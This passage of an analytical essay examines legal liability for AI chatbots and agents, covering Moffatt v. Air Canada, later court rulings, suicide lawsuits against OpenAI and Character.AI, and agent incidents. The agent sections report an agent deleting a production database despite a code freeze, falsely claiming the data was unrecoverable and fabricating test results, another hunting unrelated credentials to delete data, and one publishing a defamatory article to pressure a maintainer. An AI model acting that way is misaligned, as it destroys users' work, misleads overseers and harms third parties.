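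Air Canada's main reply on the facts was that Moffatt could have found the correct rule by following a link. Lerners, a Canadian law firm, notes that Moffatt did not read the linked page. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why that page was inherently more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Rivers seems right. The chatbot's answer named a form and a deadline, so it looked complete, and a customer booking a flight on the day of a death had little reason to look further, even if a page devoted to a policy normally carries more authority than a chat window.

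His finding of negligence is less well supported. A wrong answer does not prove that anyone was careless, and Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, regrets that the decision contains so little about why the airline was negligent. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how it built or tested the chatbot. Sookman suggests it could have done so and argued that the answer was inaccurate but not negligent.

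Air Canada also relied on its tariff, the document that sets out its contract terms, but did not supply the relevant part, so Rivers held that it had not proved a contractual defence. The airline also did not submit evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been. Rivers inferred that any such evidence would not have helped the airline, and he accepted the $380 fare that Moffatt remembered from the phone call.

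Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages. Interest of $36.14 and tribunal fees of $125 brought the total to $812.02. The damages appear to be $20 too low because of two $10 errors. Rivers put the combined price of the two tickets at $1,630.36 instead of $1,640.36, and he made an addition error in working out what the outbound flight should have cost. He also "corrected" a subtraction of Moffatt's that had been right. The sums are small, but they show that people also miss simple errors in official documents.

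### A chatbot that probably had no language model

Rivers made no finding about what kind of software the chatbot was, because the airline gave him no information about it. An Air Canada spokesperson later said that the airline had developed the chatbot before generative AI became available, according to *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, a National Magazine article for Canadian lawyers. No tribunal has tested that statement, but it fits the dates, since Moffatt used the chatbot 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

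If the spokesperson was right, an employee or contractor probably wrote the incorrect rule, or failed to update it, and the software repeated it. The case would then be good evidence of how a company disputes responsibility for automated text, but weak evidence about language models. The error would also have been easy to confirm, because anyone at the airline could presumably have asked the chatbot the same question and got the same answer. A language model can answer differently each time, so a customer who has not saved the conversation may be unable to prove what the answer was.

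On this reading, the ruling was not very new either. Sookman cites a 1972 American case where a court held an insurance company to a policy renewal that its computer had made. He also quotes a British Columbia judge who wrote that "Liability is not avoided by automating the actions in question." After learning of the spokesperson's statement, Sookman added that the decision affirms long-standing law on programmed computers and offers no insight into how the law will deal with AI chatbots.

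In the mailing-list exchange, Kelvin Low argued more broadly that a company may use any technology to make statements, "deterministic or stochastic", but should expect to be liable if they are misrepresentations. Low is persuasive that the company made the statement, since that does not depend on how the software generated the words. The technology could still matter to whether the company took reasonable care. A company that thoroughly tested a language model that gives one wrong answer in ten thousand has a better argument that it did than one that left an outdated rule on its website.

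Nobody asked whether the company that built the chatbot should share the cost, and Air Canada did not try to bring a supplier into the case. Meghan Bridges, a litigator, told the National Magazine that it is an unanswered question whether an AI company owes a duty of care to a consumer with whom it has no contract. Another lawyer, Kirsten Thompson, compared the likely dispute between a company and its AI supplier to one between an employer and a staffing agency, where the employer blames the agency for sending a bad worker and the agency blames the employer's training.

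All this limits how much one small-claims decision can show. Hedley (2024) opened the mailing-list exchange with the message *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, which called the ruling a low-level decision in which the problem was "only rather superficially analyzed". The facts are well documented, but the airline's defence was so poor that the ruling is little guide to how a better defence would fare.

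### Later chatbot cases

A German court has since dealt with a stronger version of the defence. The website of Aesthetify, a cosmetic surgery company, had a chatbot that described the company's two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title neither of them held. The website itself had never claimed that they did, according to the judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer organisation, but it had advertised that some of the company's employed doctors were specialists. The chatbot may have confused the two groups, a familiar kind of error for a language model. Aesthetify argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's statements, the law firm CMS reports.

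The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected this on 12 May 2026. Eckert (2026) explains in *Liability for AI* that the judges held the chatbot to be part of the company's own organisation, not a "third party" in competition law. The company therefore had to answer for the chatbot's statements even if it had programmed the chatbot correctly and trained it only on accurate data.

The Hamm judgment rules out the argument Sookman thought Air Canada might have made, at least for this type of claim. The case concerned an order to stop misleading consumers, and nobody had to prove a customer's loss. A claim for damages in negligence would still depend on whether the company had taken care. The judgment is not final, because the judges allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

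Schneier and Sanders describe a June 2026 ruling in which a German court also rejected the argument that users could check the information for themselves. The court held Google liable for the AI summaries above its search results, treating them as an expression of Google's own business. It also rejected Google's argument that people generally know not to trust AI output blindly. Sookman had earlier wondered whether it is reasonable to rely on an AI system that is known to make mistakes. If courts elsewhere follow the German ruling, a company will not be able to escape liability merely because its product is known to be unreliable.

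The law firm DLA Piper (2026) counts the Hamm case among the emerging signs that judges will treat chatbot statements like static content. Rivers's reasoning in *Moffatt* was similar, and the German rulings agree with it, but the German courts were applying their own law and had no obligation to follow a Canadian small-claims tribunal.

The Drive's *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* (2026) describes a Canadian dealership whose chatbot offered a customer $27,162.79 for a used car. After a human employee's miscommunication, the chatbot mistook the amount the customer still owed for the dealership's offer. Despite the headline, no court forced the dealership to pay. It reinstated the offer after CBC News contacted it. Publicity can evidently resolve such disputes faster than a tribunal, but only for customers whose complaint interests a journalist.

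### California's ban on the defence

California's governor approved the Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), known as AB 316, on 13 October 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Under the law, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm".

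The law covers both chatbots and agents because it defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. But that definition might exclude a chatbot that only repeats scripted answers, as Air Canada's seems to have done.

There was little evidence that anyone needed the ban. The Senate committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the defence. The Assembly committee called the defence "theoretical", found no sign that anyone had used it in California and doubted that it would work. Supporters at the University of San Diego (2025) wrote to the governor that the bill clarified "what even the opposition agrees should be the law".

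TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill mainly because they feared courts would read it as excluding any evidence about an AI system's behaviour, even evidence about whether the harm was foreseeable or whether somebody else was partly to blame. Senate amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence would remain, according to a later bill analysis, the California Legislature's *AB 316*. Under the final text, defendants may still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

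The amendment was a reasonable answer to the objection, but it leaves open an argument that matters more for agents than for chatbots. The Assembly committee had warned that autonomous systems could strain the law of negligence, which generally makes people liable only for harm they could have foreseen. It quoted an earlier committee analysis that said the bill was meant to stop defendants from arguing that an AI system had acted unforeseeably. Yet the final text still lets companies offer evidence for nearly the same argument. A company may not argue that its agent acted on its own, but it can argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do.

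This makes little difference in a case like Moffatt's, since anyone can foresee that a wrong answer about refunds will cost a customer money. But it could decide a case about an agent that reached its goal in a way nobody had considered. Courts have had less than a year to work out how to distinguish the two kinds of case.

### A ruling on a system that acts

An American appeals court has now considered a system that acts, the assistant built into the Comet browser from the AI company Perplexity. The assistant can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon sued, and a district court barred the assistant from Amazon's store while the case continued. On 4 August 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted that order. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the decision as the first federal appeals ruling on how AI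 agents fit under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against unauthorised access to computers.

The judges held that Amazon was unlikely to win under that law or a similar Californian one. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) quotes their reasoning that when someone gives the assistant a task on Amazon's site, it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers". According to another passage, on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site. The judges concluded that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently".

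Rivers and the Ninth Circuit both declined to treat the software as an actor in its own right. Rivers held the company that offered the chatbot responsible to the person using it, while the Ninth Circuit attributed the agent's access to the person using it. Moffatt only received information, so no one could sensibly attribute the chatbot's statement to Moffatt. An agent's user gives it a task, and the effects may fall on a third party, as they did on Amazon in the Ninth Circuit case. The user, as the agent's operator, therefore becomes another candidate for responsibility.

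The ruling is narrow. It concerns who "accessed" a computer under anti-hacking laws, at an early stage of the case, and the assistant was carrying out tasks its users had chosen. It does not settle whether a user must pay when an agent does something the user never asked for. Mealey's *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity* (2026) reports that the judges noted the limits of their holding.

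Companies and legislators are trying to answer that question in advance. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. On 1 October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, that would expose both the builders of agents and the businesses that run them to civil and criminal liability for hacking. The provider's terms may determine whether it or its customer bears a loss, but they would not ordinarily bind someone the agent harms who never agreed to them.

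## Lawsuits over deaths after long chatbot conversations

Families who sue over a suicide must show that months of conversation with a chatbot contributed to a death that may have had several causes. That is much harder to prove than Jake Moffatt's reliance on Air Canada's chatbot, which he could show with two plane tickets. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, over the death of her son Sewell Setzer. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, sued over his use of ChatGPT. Neither case has produced a finding that a chatbot caused a death, and most of what the public knows about the conversations comes from the families' allegations.

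### When the families found out

Setzer began using Character.AI shortly after he turned 14 in April 2023, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. He died by suicide on 28 February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued on 22 October 2024, the Daily Journal reports. She must have known about the conversations by then, about eighteen months after he started using the app. The date she first read them would be a better measure of discovery, but the court did not need to establish it.

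The dates in the Raine case are more precise. Adam Raine started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), which the lawyer Jay Edelson and colleagues filed for his parents, dates an early remark about suicide to December 2024. Adam died on 11 April 2025, aged 16. His father, Matthew Raine (2025), told a Senate committee that the family had no idea Adam was suicidal, and that when they got into his phone about a week later, they expected to find bullying or trouble on social media. They sued on 26 August, 137 days after his death.

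The failure cannot be dated to a single day, so the time to discovery depends on the starting point. Discovery took between three and a half and four and a half months from the December remark, and at most seven weeks from March, when the family says Adam sent ChatGPT photographs of injuries from suicide attempts. The harm was delayed as well as discovered late, since by the family's account the danger grew over those months. Someone who read the conversations in December could have seen enough to worry, though not everything his parents later found.

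### Why nobody noticed earlier

Other people rarely have a reason to read a private conversation with a chatbot. Some chatbot errors still reach someone else. A false citation goes to an opposing lawyer, and a passenger who wants a refund has to tell the airline what its chatbot promised. But Adam's messages went only to ChatGPT, so the only person who could check the conversation was the teenager at risk.

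In the early months, a parent reading the chats might have found nothing decisive in any one reply. When Adam wrote in December that the possibility of suicide calmed his anxiety, ChatGPT replied that there was no shame in the feeling and that many anxious people found comfort in similar thoughts. A counsellor might say something similar before referring him for help. The Raines argue that the harm from such replies accumulated. ChatGPT's memory feature, which OpenAI had turned on by default, carried personal details from one conversation to the next. The Raines allege that by March 2025 Adam was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT and that it was gradually replacing the people around him.

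This explanation fits the early months better than the last weeks. According to the Raine complaint, OpenAI's automated moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. The family also alleges that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations or sent messages to human reviewers but chose not to do so for self-harm content. If these figures are right, many individual messages were alarming by the spring, and the problem was that no one who could have helped was reading them.

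Scoring messages one at a time can also miss risks that are obvious from the whole conversation. The family alleges that the last image Adam uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk, even though months of earlier messages made its meaning plain. OpenAI has acknowledged that some safeguards might not take effect in longer conversations, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). The Raines cite test results that OpenAI published with a later model, GPT-5. In those tests, GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time, but 73.5% in conversations with several turns. The drop supports the family's account, although the two tests may have differed in difficulty as well as length.

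In one alleged exchange, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would try to stop him. ChatGPT told him not to, and offered their conversation as "the first place where someone actually sees you". If the full transcript confirms this, it is probably the family's most specific evidence, because it shows ChatGPT discouraging a step that might have alerted his parents.

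OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) says that parents who use them receive safety notifications about their teenagers' use of ChatGPT. The notifications presumably help only families who have set up the controls. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died on 22 April 2026, allege that ChatGPT never alerted them in the 23 days after he asked it about ending his life, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026).

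### The dispute over causation

The Raines claim that defects in GPT-4o's design were a "substantial factor" in Adam's death. Under California law, a substantial factor need not be the only cause, but a company is generally not liable if the same harm would have happened anyway. The dispute is therefore more about whether Adam would have died without ChatGPT than about whether he had other troubles.

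In the family's account of how the design contributed, memory and human-like expressions of empathy made ChatGPT seem like a confidant. Flattering replies confirmed whatever Adam said, and offers to keep talking drew him back. As he relied on it more, he turned less to people who might have intervened. They say it then gave him information about methods and offered to help him write a suicide note. The family also points out that ChatGPT would refuse outright to reproduce copyrighted text, which they take as proof that OpenAI could have made it refuse here too.

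A family that argues about ChatGPT's design does not need to find one fatal message, but the argument has another difficulty, because every other user of GPT-4o had much the same design. According to OpenAI data reported by the television station WKBW, 0.15% of the company's estimated 800 million users, or more than a million people, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Some of them would die by suicide even if ChatGPT influenced nobody, so a death after such a conversation is by itself weak evidence that ChatGPT caused it. But if ChatGPT increased the risk even slightly across a million people, that could mean many deaths.

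OpenAI answered the suit on 25 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes its statement that a full reading of the chat history shows that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". The company mainly cited his earlier risk factors, other possible causes, the safety messages he received and his breach of its terms. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations* reports that OpenAI also expressed scepticism in the filing about the "extent that any 'cause' can be attributed to" the death.

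Both sides accept that Adam said his suicidal thoughts began long before he used ChatGPT, and his parents' complaint quotes him telling it that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. This makes it more plausible that he would have died anyway, but it doesn't rule out that ChatGPT contributed, since it may be most dangerous to people who are already vulnerable. He had apparently lived with such thoughts for about five years before the months of heavy use, which weakly suggests that something changed, though a great deal changes between 11 and 16.

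Medication may have been one such change. In *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, Thubron reports OpenAI's claim that Adam told the chatbot he had increased his dose of a drug, which he said worsened his depression and made him suicidal. OpenAI also claims he told the chatbot that people he trusted had ignored his repeated cries for help. These would be serious alternative explanations, but they rest on what a distressed teenager typed, and the transcript is much weaker evidence that his statements were true than that he made them.

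The Habib family's case may test how much prior vulnerability can explain these deaths, because Mathias's parents say he had no history of mental health problems. They say a police investigation also found none and identified prolonged philosophical discussions with AI as a contributing factor. A court should treat the parents' impression with some caution, because the Raines also had no idea their son was struggling. The police findings could carry more weight if the investigators explain how they reached them.

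OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. The Raines acknowledge that ChatGPT sometimes provided crisis resources but call them perfunctory, because it then continued the discussion. The count is relevant, but one would need the surrounding messages to tell whether Adam repeatedly refused help or ChatGPT kept repeating a response that plainly wasn't working.

The terms-of-service argument is the weakest on causation. OpenAI prohibits users from asking ChatGPT for advice about self-harm, and its answer to the lawsuit blames the death partly on Adam's "misuse". Breaking a rule may affect how a court divides responsibility, but it does not stop ChatGPT's replies from influencing the person who reads them. OpenAI also could not easily claim that it never expected such questions, since it trains ChatGPT to direct people to crisis hotlines. Edelson replied that Adam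 had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". That claim is also contested, because OpenAI says it designed safeguards for precisely these conversations.

### What a complete transcript leaves open

The Raine case has far better records than most chatbot failures. ChatGPT stored the conversations and the family recovered them, so the system involved is known. A complete transcript can show what Adam and ChatGPT each wrote and when. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the lawsuit quoted "selective portions" of the chats that needed more context, and a judge with the complete transcript can check whether they did.

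Most outsiders cannot make the same check. OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal in November 2025. By 17 December the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed, and OpenAI said it would follow the court's decision on what to make public. The full conversations were still not public later that month, according to a Washington Post article that Currier (2025) quotes.

The family's lawyers shared account data with the Post, whose analysis found 74 warnings against suicide, according to Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*. OpenAI's figure of more than 100 refers to directions to seek help. Both counts could be accurate if one includes suggestions to talk to a relative and the other includes only explicit warnings. The court could probably resolve the difference within days if it had the whole transcript and an agreed definition.

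No definition would show what Adam would have done without ChatGPT, since the transcript covers only what happened when he used it. He might have confided in a friend, looked elsewhere for the same information, or told nobody. The mother of Sophie, another person who died after confiding in ChatGPT, similarly told WKBW that the family could not know whether her daughter would have been more inclined to confide in a person if she had not confided in the chatbot.

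Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. Their estates brought separate suits. On 13 April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg in San Francisco allowed the suit by Soelberg's estate to continue alongside the one by Adams's estate, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT caused Adams's death was "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused Soelberg's suicide. The same transcripts might therefore support only one of the two claims.

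Evidence from outside the transcripts could reduce the uncertainty. Researchers could compare outcomes among similar people who did and did not use a chatbot heavily, or check whether outcomes changed after a company altered its safeguards. Such studies would help establish whether long conversations can raise the risk of suicide. A court deciding a single case would still need medical records and testimony from people who knew the person who died, and it might have to accept an answer that is only more likely than not, as civil courts routinely do.

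### What the courts have decided

In January 2025, Character Technologies asked Judge Anne Conway, who heard the Garcia case in a Florida federal court, to dismiss the suit. She did not have to decide causation, because a judge considering such a request assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether the law would provide a remedy. The company argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech under the US Constitution, barred the whole case. AEI quotes the company as saying in its motion that courts had consistently dismissed similar claims against media and technology companies, including claims over speech that allegedly caused a minor's suicide.

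Conway rejected most of the motion on 21 May 2025. She wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output was speech "at this stage", according to the Free Speech Center. But she accepted that Character Technologies could invoke its users' right to receive that output. The two positions are hard to reconcile, since a right to receive speech applies only if the output is speech. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, calls her First Amendment analysis "cursory" on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. She left room to reconsider, so the ruling should not be read as deciding that chatbot output has no constitutional protection.

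She also treated Character.AI as a product, which allowed Garcia to use the law on defective products. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes her requirement that the claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the product question as still open after the ruling. That understates what Conway wrote, but an early ruling by one trial judge does have limited reach.

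Her distinction makes causation harder to prove. A family that can sue only over the chatbot's design has to show that the design contributed to the death, but users experience that design mostly through the chatbot's words. It is fairly easy to separate a missing age check or a failure to end a conversation from what the chatbot wrote, but harder to separate a flattering tone, because the flattery is in the words themselves.

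Conway dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. Futurism reports that the product claims went ahead against Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. Goldman cautioned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like these might give plaintiffs "false hope" about the final outcome.

Garcia's case can no longer show whether he was right, because the parties settled by January 2026, before the court reached the merits. No jury will decide whether the app was defective or caused Setzer's death, and no appeals court will review Conway's reasoning in that case. The settlement is also poor evidence of what the defendants believed, because companies settle both when they expect to lose and when they want to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial they might win.

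Raine is now one of twelve lawsuits that the San Francisco Superior Court has coordinated. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises eight of them. Five of the eight concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Coordination lets one judge deal with questions the cases share, such as what OpenAI knew about GPT-4o, but it cannot produce one answer on causation for people with such different lives.

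Those shared questions were largely unresolved when National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reviewed the proceeding on 25 May. OpenAI had called ChatGPT a "software based service", which could take it outside product law. The court also had to consider free speech, whether the usual tests for a defective design suit language models, and Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told the Daily Journal that Section 230 does not apply because OpenAI itself publishes ChatGPT's output. Accounts of the proceeding from May and June report no trial and no ruling on whether ChatGPT caused Adam's death.

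In March 2026 a California jury accepted a comparable argument about social media, finding Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The verdict suggests that plaintiffs can prove a product's design harmed people gradually, although proving that a chatbot contributed to a suicide may be harder. On 16 October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), part of the Raines' legal team, announced three more lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Habib family's.

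### Still chatbots, with some features of agents

Character.AI and ChatGPT acted as chatbots in these conversations, because their output could affect Setzer and Adam only when the two read it. Directness of impact, one of the four marks of agency that Chan and colleagues proposed, was therefore very low. Memory raises a system slightly on another mark, long-term planning, because each reply can depend on what the user disclosed weeks earlier, but storing personal details is still far from carrying out a plan.

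Training a chatbot to prolong conversations would be a larger step toward agency, since it would give the system a measurable objective to pursue over time. The Raines allege that OpenAI optimised GPT-4o for engagement. If they are right, GPT-4o resembled the engagement-driven recommendation systems in the 2023 paper. No court has tested that allegation. But the harm the families describe is slow and cumulative, the kind that the paper predicted would increase with agency. The systems that allegedly caused it only answered messages in these conversations.

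## Two agent failures noticed at once: a deleted database and a published attack on a programmer

Some agent failures come to light much faster than most of the chatbot failures described so far. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, a company whose customers build software by describing what they want, deleted a database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. He found out within about a day. In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer, and posted the link where he would see it. Nobody doubted whose agent had deleted the database, but the person who ran Rathbun came forward only anonymously.

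### A deletion during a code freeze

Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who start software businesses. He was trying out "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program and lets AI write it. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he had worked with Replit's agent for nine days on an app for browsing a database of business contacts. Replit hosted both the app and the database.

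Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports his claim that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. SFist (2025) describes screenshots he posted in which the agent wrote that it had disregarded a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent deleted the live production database anyway. The directive was supposed to let Lemkin check changes first, but it was only text that the agent was meant to follow, and the agent was still technically able to run the command without him.

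The best evidence on timing is Lemkin's post of 18 July, reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*. The post describes the previous day's work and then the deletion, so the agent probably deleted the data on 17 July. The AI Incident Database's *Replit* page dates the incident to 18 July. Either way, Lemkin discovered the loss within about a day, possibly within hours.

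Lemkin could identify the system without delay because he was using only one agent, and it confirmed the deletion when he asked. Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* that Replit's chief executive had responded publicly by 23 July. According to Geeks Around Globe, he apologised and introduced fixes that included separate databases and safer ways to undo changes. Air Canada, by comparison, took 89 days to admit its chatbot's error. Replit had a stronger incentive to respond quickly, since a well-known customer was describing the failure to people who might buy its product.

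### The agent's false answer about recovery

After deleting the data, the agent told Lemkin that nobody could restore it. He tried Replit's rollback feature anyway and got the data back, according to a blog post by Vanlightly. The Stack notes that Lemkin at first seemed to believe the agent, although Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback that would also reverse database changes.

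A false answer like this can delay repair even when the failure is discovered immediately. A customer who believes the data is gone may start rebuilding it by hand, or tell other people it is lost, when a working copy still exists. Lemkin avoided most of this harm by testing the claim. Someone with less experience, or less reason to distrust the agent, might not have tried. Vibe coding is partly aimed at people who can't program, and they are the least able to tell whether an agent's technical explanation is correct.

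The agent's explanation of why it had deleted the database was no more reliable. It wrote that it had "panicked" and called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment". A language model can produce a fluent apology without any access to what caused its earlier output, though people tend to read such statements as confessions. Even a true report of panic would not help an engineer find the fault the way a log of the commands and the permissions behind them would. Steven Schwartz made a similar mistake in *Mata v. Avianca* when he asked ChatGPT to vouch for a case it had invented.

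Replit's agent also reportedly produced fake data and fabricated test results. Lemkin saw this as an attempted cover-up, SFist reports, but the public evidence doesn't establish that intention, since language models also invent records when there is nothing to cover up. These failures were potentially harder to notice than the deletion, because made-up contacts and test results look much like real ones. Lemkin had already complained about "lies" and "making up fake data" before the database disappeared, Tom's Hardware reports, so he was watching the agent more closely than a typical customer would.

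People soon notice when data in regular use is deleted, because an app that depends on a missing database won't work properly the next time someone opens it. An agent that deleted an old archive might go unnoticed for years. An agent that enters another organisation's computers may leave everything there working, which is one reason some intrusions of 2026 came to light only months later. The deletion in Lemkin's case was therefore discovered quickly because of the kind of damage, and it would have been discovered about as quickly if a careless employee had deleted the data.

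### The PocketOS deletion and who was to blame

A similar deletion in 2026 was also obvious almost immediately, but more companies shared the blame. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, published on 25 April 2026, that a coding agent had deleted the company's production database and its backups with one command "yesterday afternoon". That puts the deletion on Friday 24 April, although ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives the Friday as the 25th. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

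According to a summary on Bubbles, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it found credentials that did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do that, it needed a token, a string of characters that gives software access as a password does for a person. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting production data. Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation, and the backups were lost too because Railway stored them in the same volume.

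An AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database and backups in nine seconds. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage for the company and its customers. According to ChatAI, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, helped restore data within an hour of joining the public discussion. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that PocketOS eventually got its data back.

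At least four parties could have prevented the loss or made it smaller:

- PocketOS, the user, left a powerful token in a file that the agent could read. Freedom of the Press Foundation partly blames a decision to give the agent access to the production system, and TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* criticises the company for running it against live infrastructure. The Verge reports, however, that PocketOS had not realised the token allowed this. If so, the company was careless with a credential but did not knowingly let the agent delete production data.
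- Cursor, the agent vendor, supplied a tool that could go looking for credentials outside its task and use them without asking.
- Anthropic, the model developer, trained the model that chose deletion as a way to fix a credential problem. Crane blamed "Cursor running Anthropic's flagship Claude Opus 4.6" as if they were one thing, and an outsider would struggle to separate them, since the agent's conduct depends on the model, the vendor's instructions to it and the permissions it has.
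- Railway, the hosting provider, issued a token with far more power than its purpose required, carried out an irreversible command without confirmation and kept the backups where the same command would destroy them.

Railway's design probably did most to turn a mistake into a disaster. A tired programmer or a faulty script with the same token could have caused the same loss, and separate backups would have limited it whoever was at fault. But few employees would have done what the agent did, which was to respond to a credential problem in a test system by searching unrelated files for another credential and then deleting a storage volume to see if that helped. Crane's post was fair in blaming Railway as well as Cursor's agent, but as a customer of both companies he had an obvious interest in emphasising their share of the blame over his own.

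Some of this story also comes from the agent's own account, and The Verge warned readers to treat the details with caution for that reason. Crane asked the agent to explain itself and wrote in his subtitle that it had "confessed in writing". Railway's records could presumably show which token sent the command and when, but not why the agent deleted the volume. The credential mismatch is therefore a plausible explanation that engineers would still need to check against Cursor's logs. The OECD's AI-generated summary attributes the deletion to the agent "misinterpreting a routine task", which is vaguer than Crane's account and no better established.

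PocketOS knew which agent, model and host were involved by the time Crane posted. The difficulty was dividing responsibility among named companies, a complicated but ordinary commercial dispute. Cooper helped repair much of the damage, but that didn't settle who should have paid for the outage.

### An agent attacks a maintainer

The Rathbun case started with a small change to matplotlib, a free charting library for the programming language Python. Programmers download it about 130 million times a month. Shambaugh is one of its maintainers, the volunteers who decide which changes to accept. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he explains that a flood of poor AI-written submissions had led the project to require that a human understand any new code.

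The agent behind the MJ Rathbun account on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run AI agents on their own machines with little supervision. It responded to an invitation to replace one method of combining arrays of numbers with a faster one. *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026) describes how the agent mechanically replaced all 52 uses of the slower method across 20 files, a change that failed the project's automated checks almost immediately. The agent later narrowed the change to three places that it reported were safe, and measured a 36% reduction in running time.

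Shambaugh closed the submission because the maintainers had reserved the task for newcomers. He had spent longer describing the task than the change itself would have taken him, so that a beginner could learn from it. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and machine-dependent to be worth having, so they would not have accepted the code from anyone.

The agent then searched Shambaugh's contribution history and published an article of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It accused him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy, and presented invented details as facts. It claimed that he had rejected the code "Not because it broke anything". That may have been true of the final version, but the article left out the failed first attempt, which the agent had described in an earlier post.

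*Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026) put the time from submission to public fight at two hours. This is only a rough guide, because the figure comes from the agent and its post about the failed first attempt is dated the previous day. The article was undoubtedly discovered quickly. The agent commented on the closed submission with a link to the article, adding "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib", according to Willison, a programmer who wrote about the affair the next day. Shambaugh spent hours that same day drafting a reply.

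Shambaugh found out quickly because the article was meant to pressure him, and it could do that only if he saw it. If the agent had published the same text without posting the link, he might have learned of it much later, perhaps from a prospective employer who had looked him up. He raised a similar worry, asking what would happen if a future employer's AI system found the article and believed it. He also observed that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, usually where people had linked directly to its article. Learning of the article early let him respond, but it did not undo the effect on people who had read only one side.

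### What nobody could tell from the account

The text, the account and its public activity were visible from the first day. Shambaugh had already recognised the author as an AI agent, and Willison (2026) noticed that its profile was full of the crab and lobster emoji that OpenClaw users favour. But the public did not know who ran the agent, which model it used, what its instructions were, or whether a person had told it to attack him.

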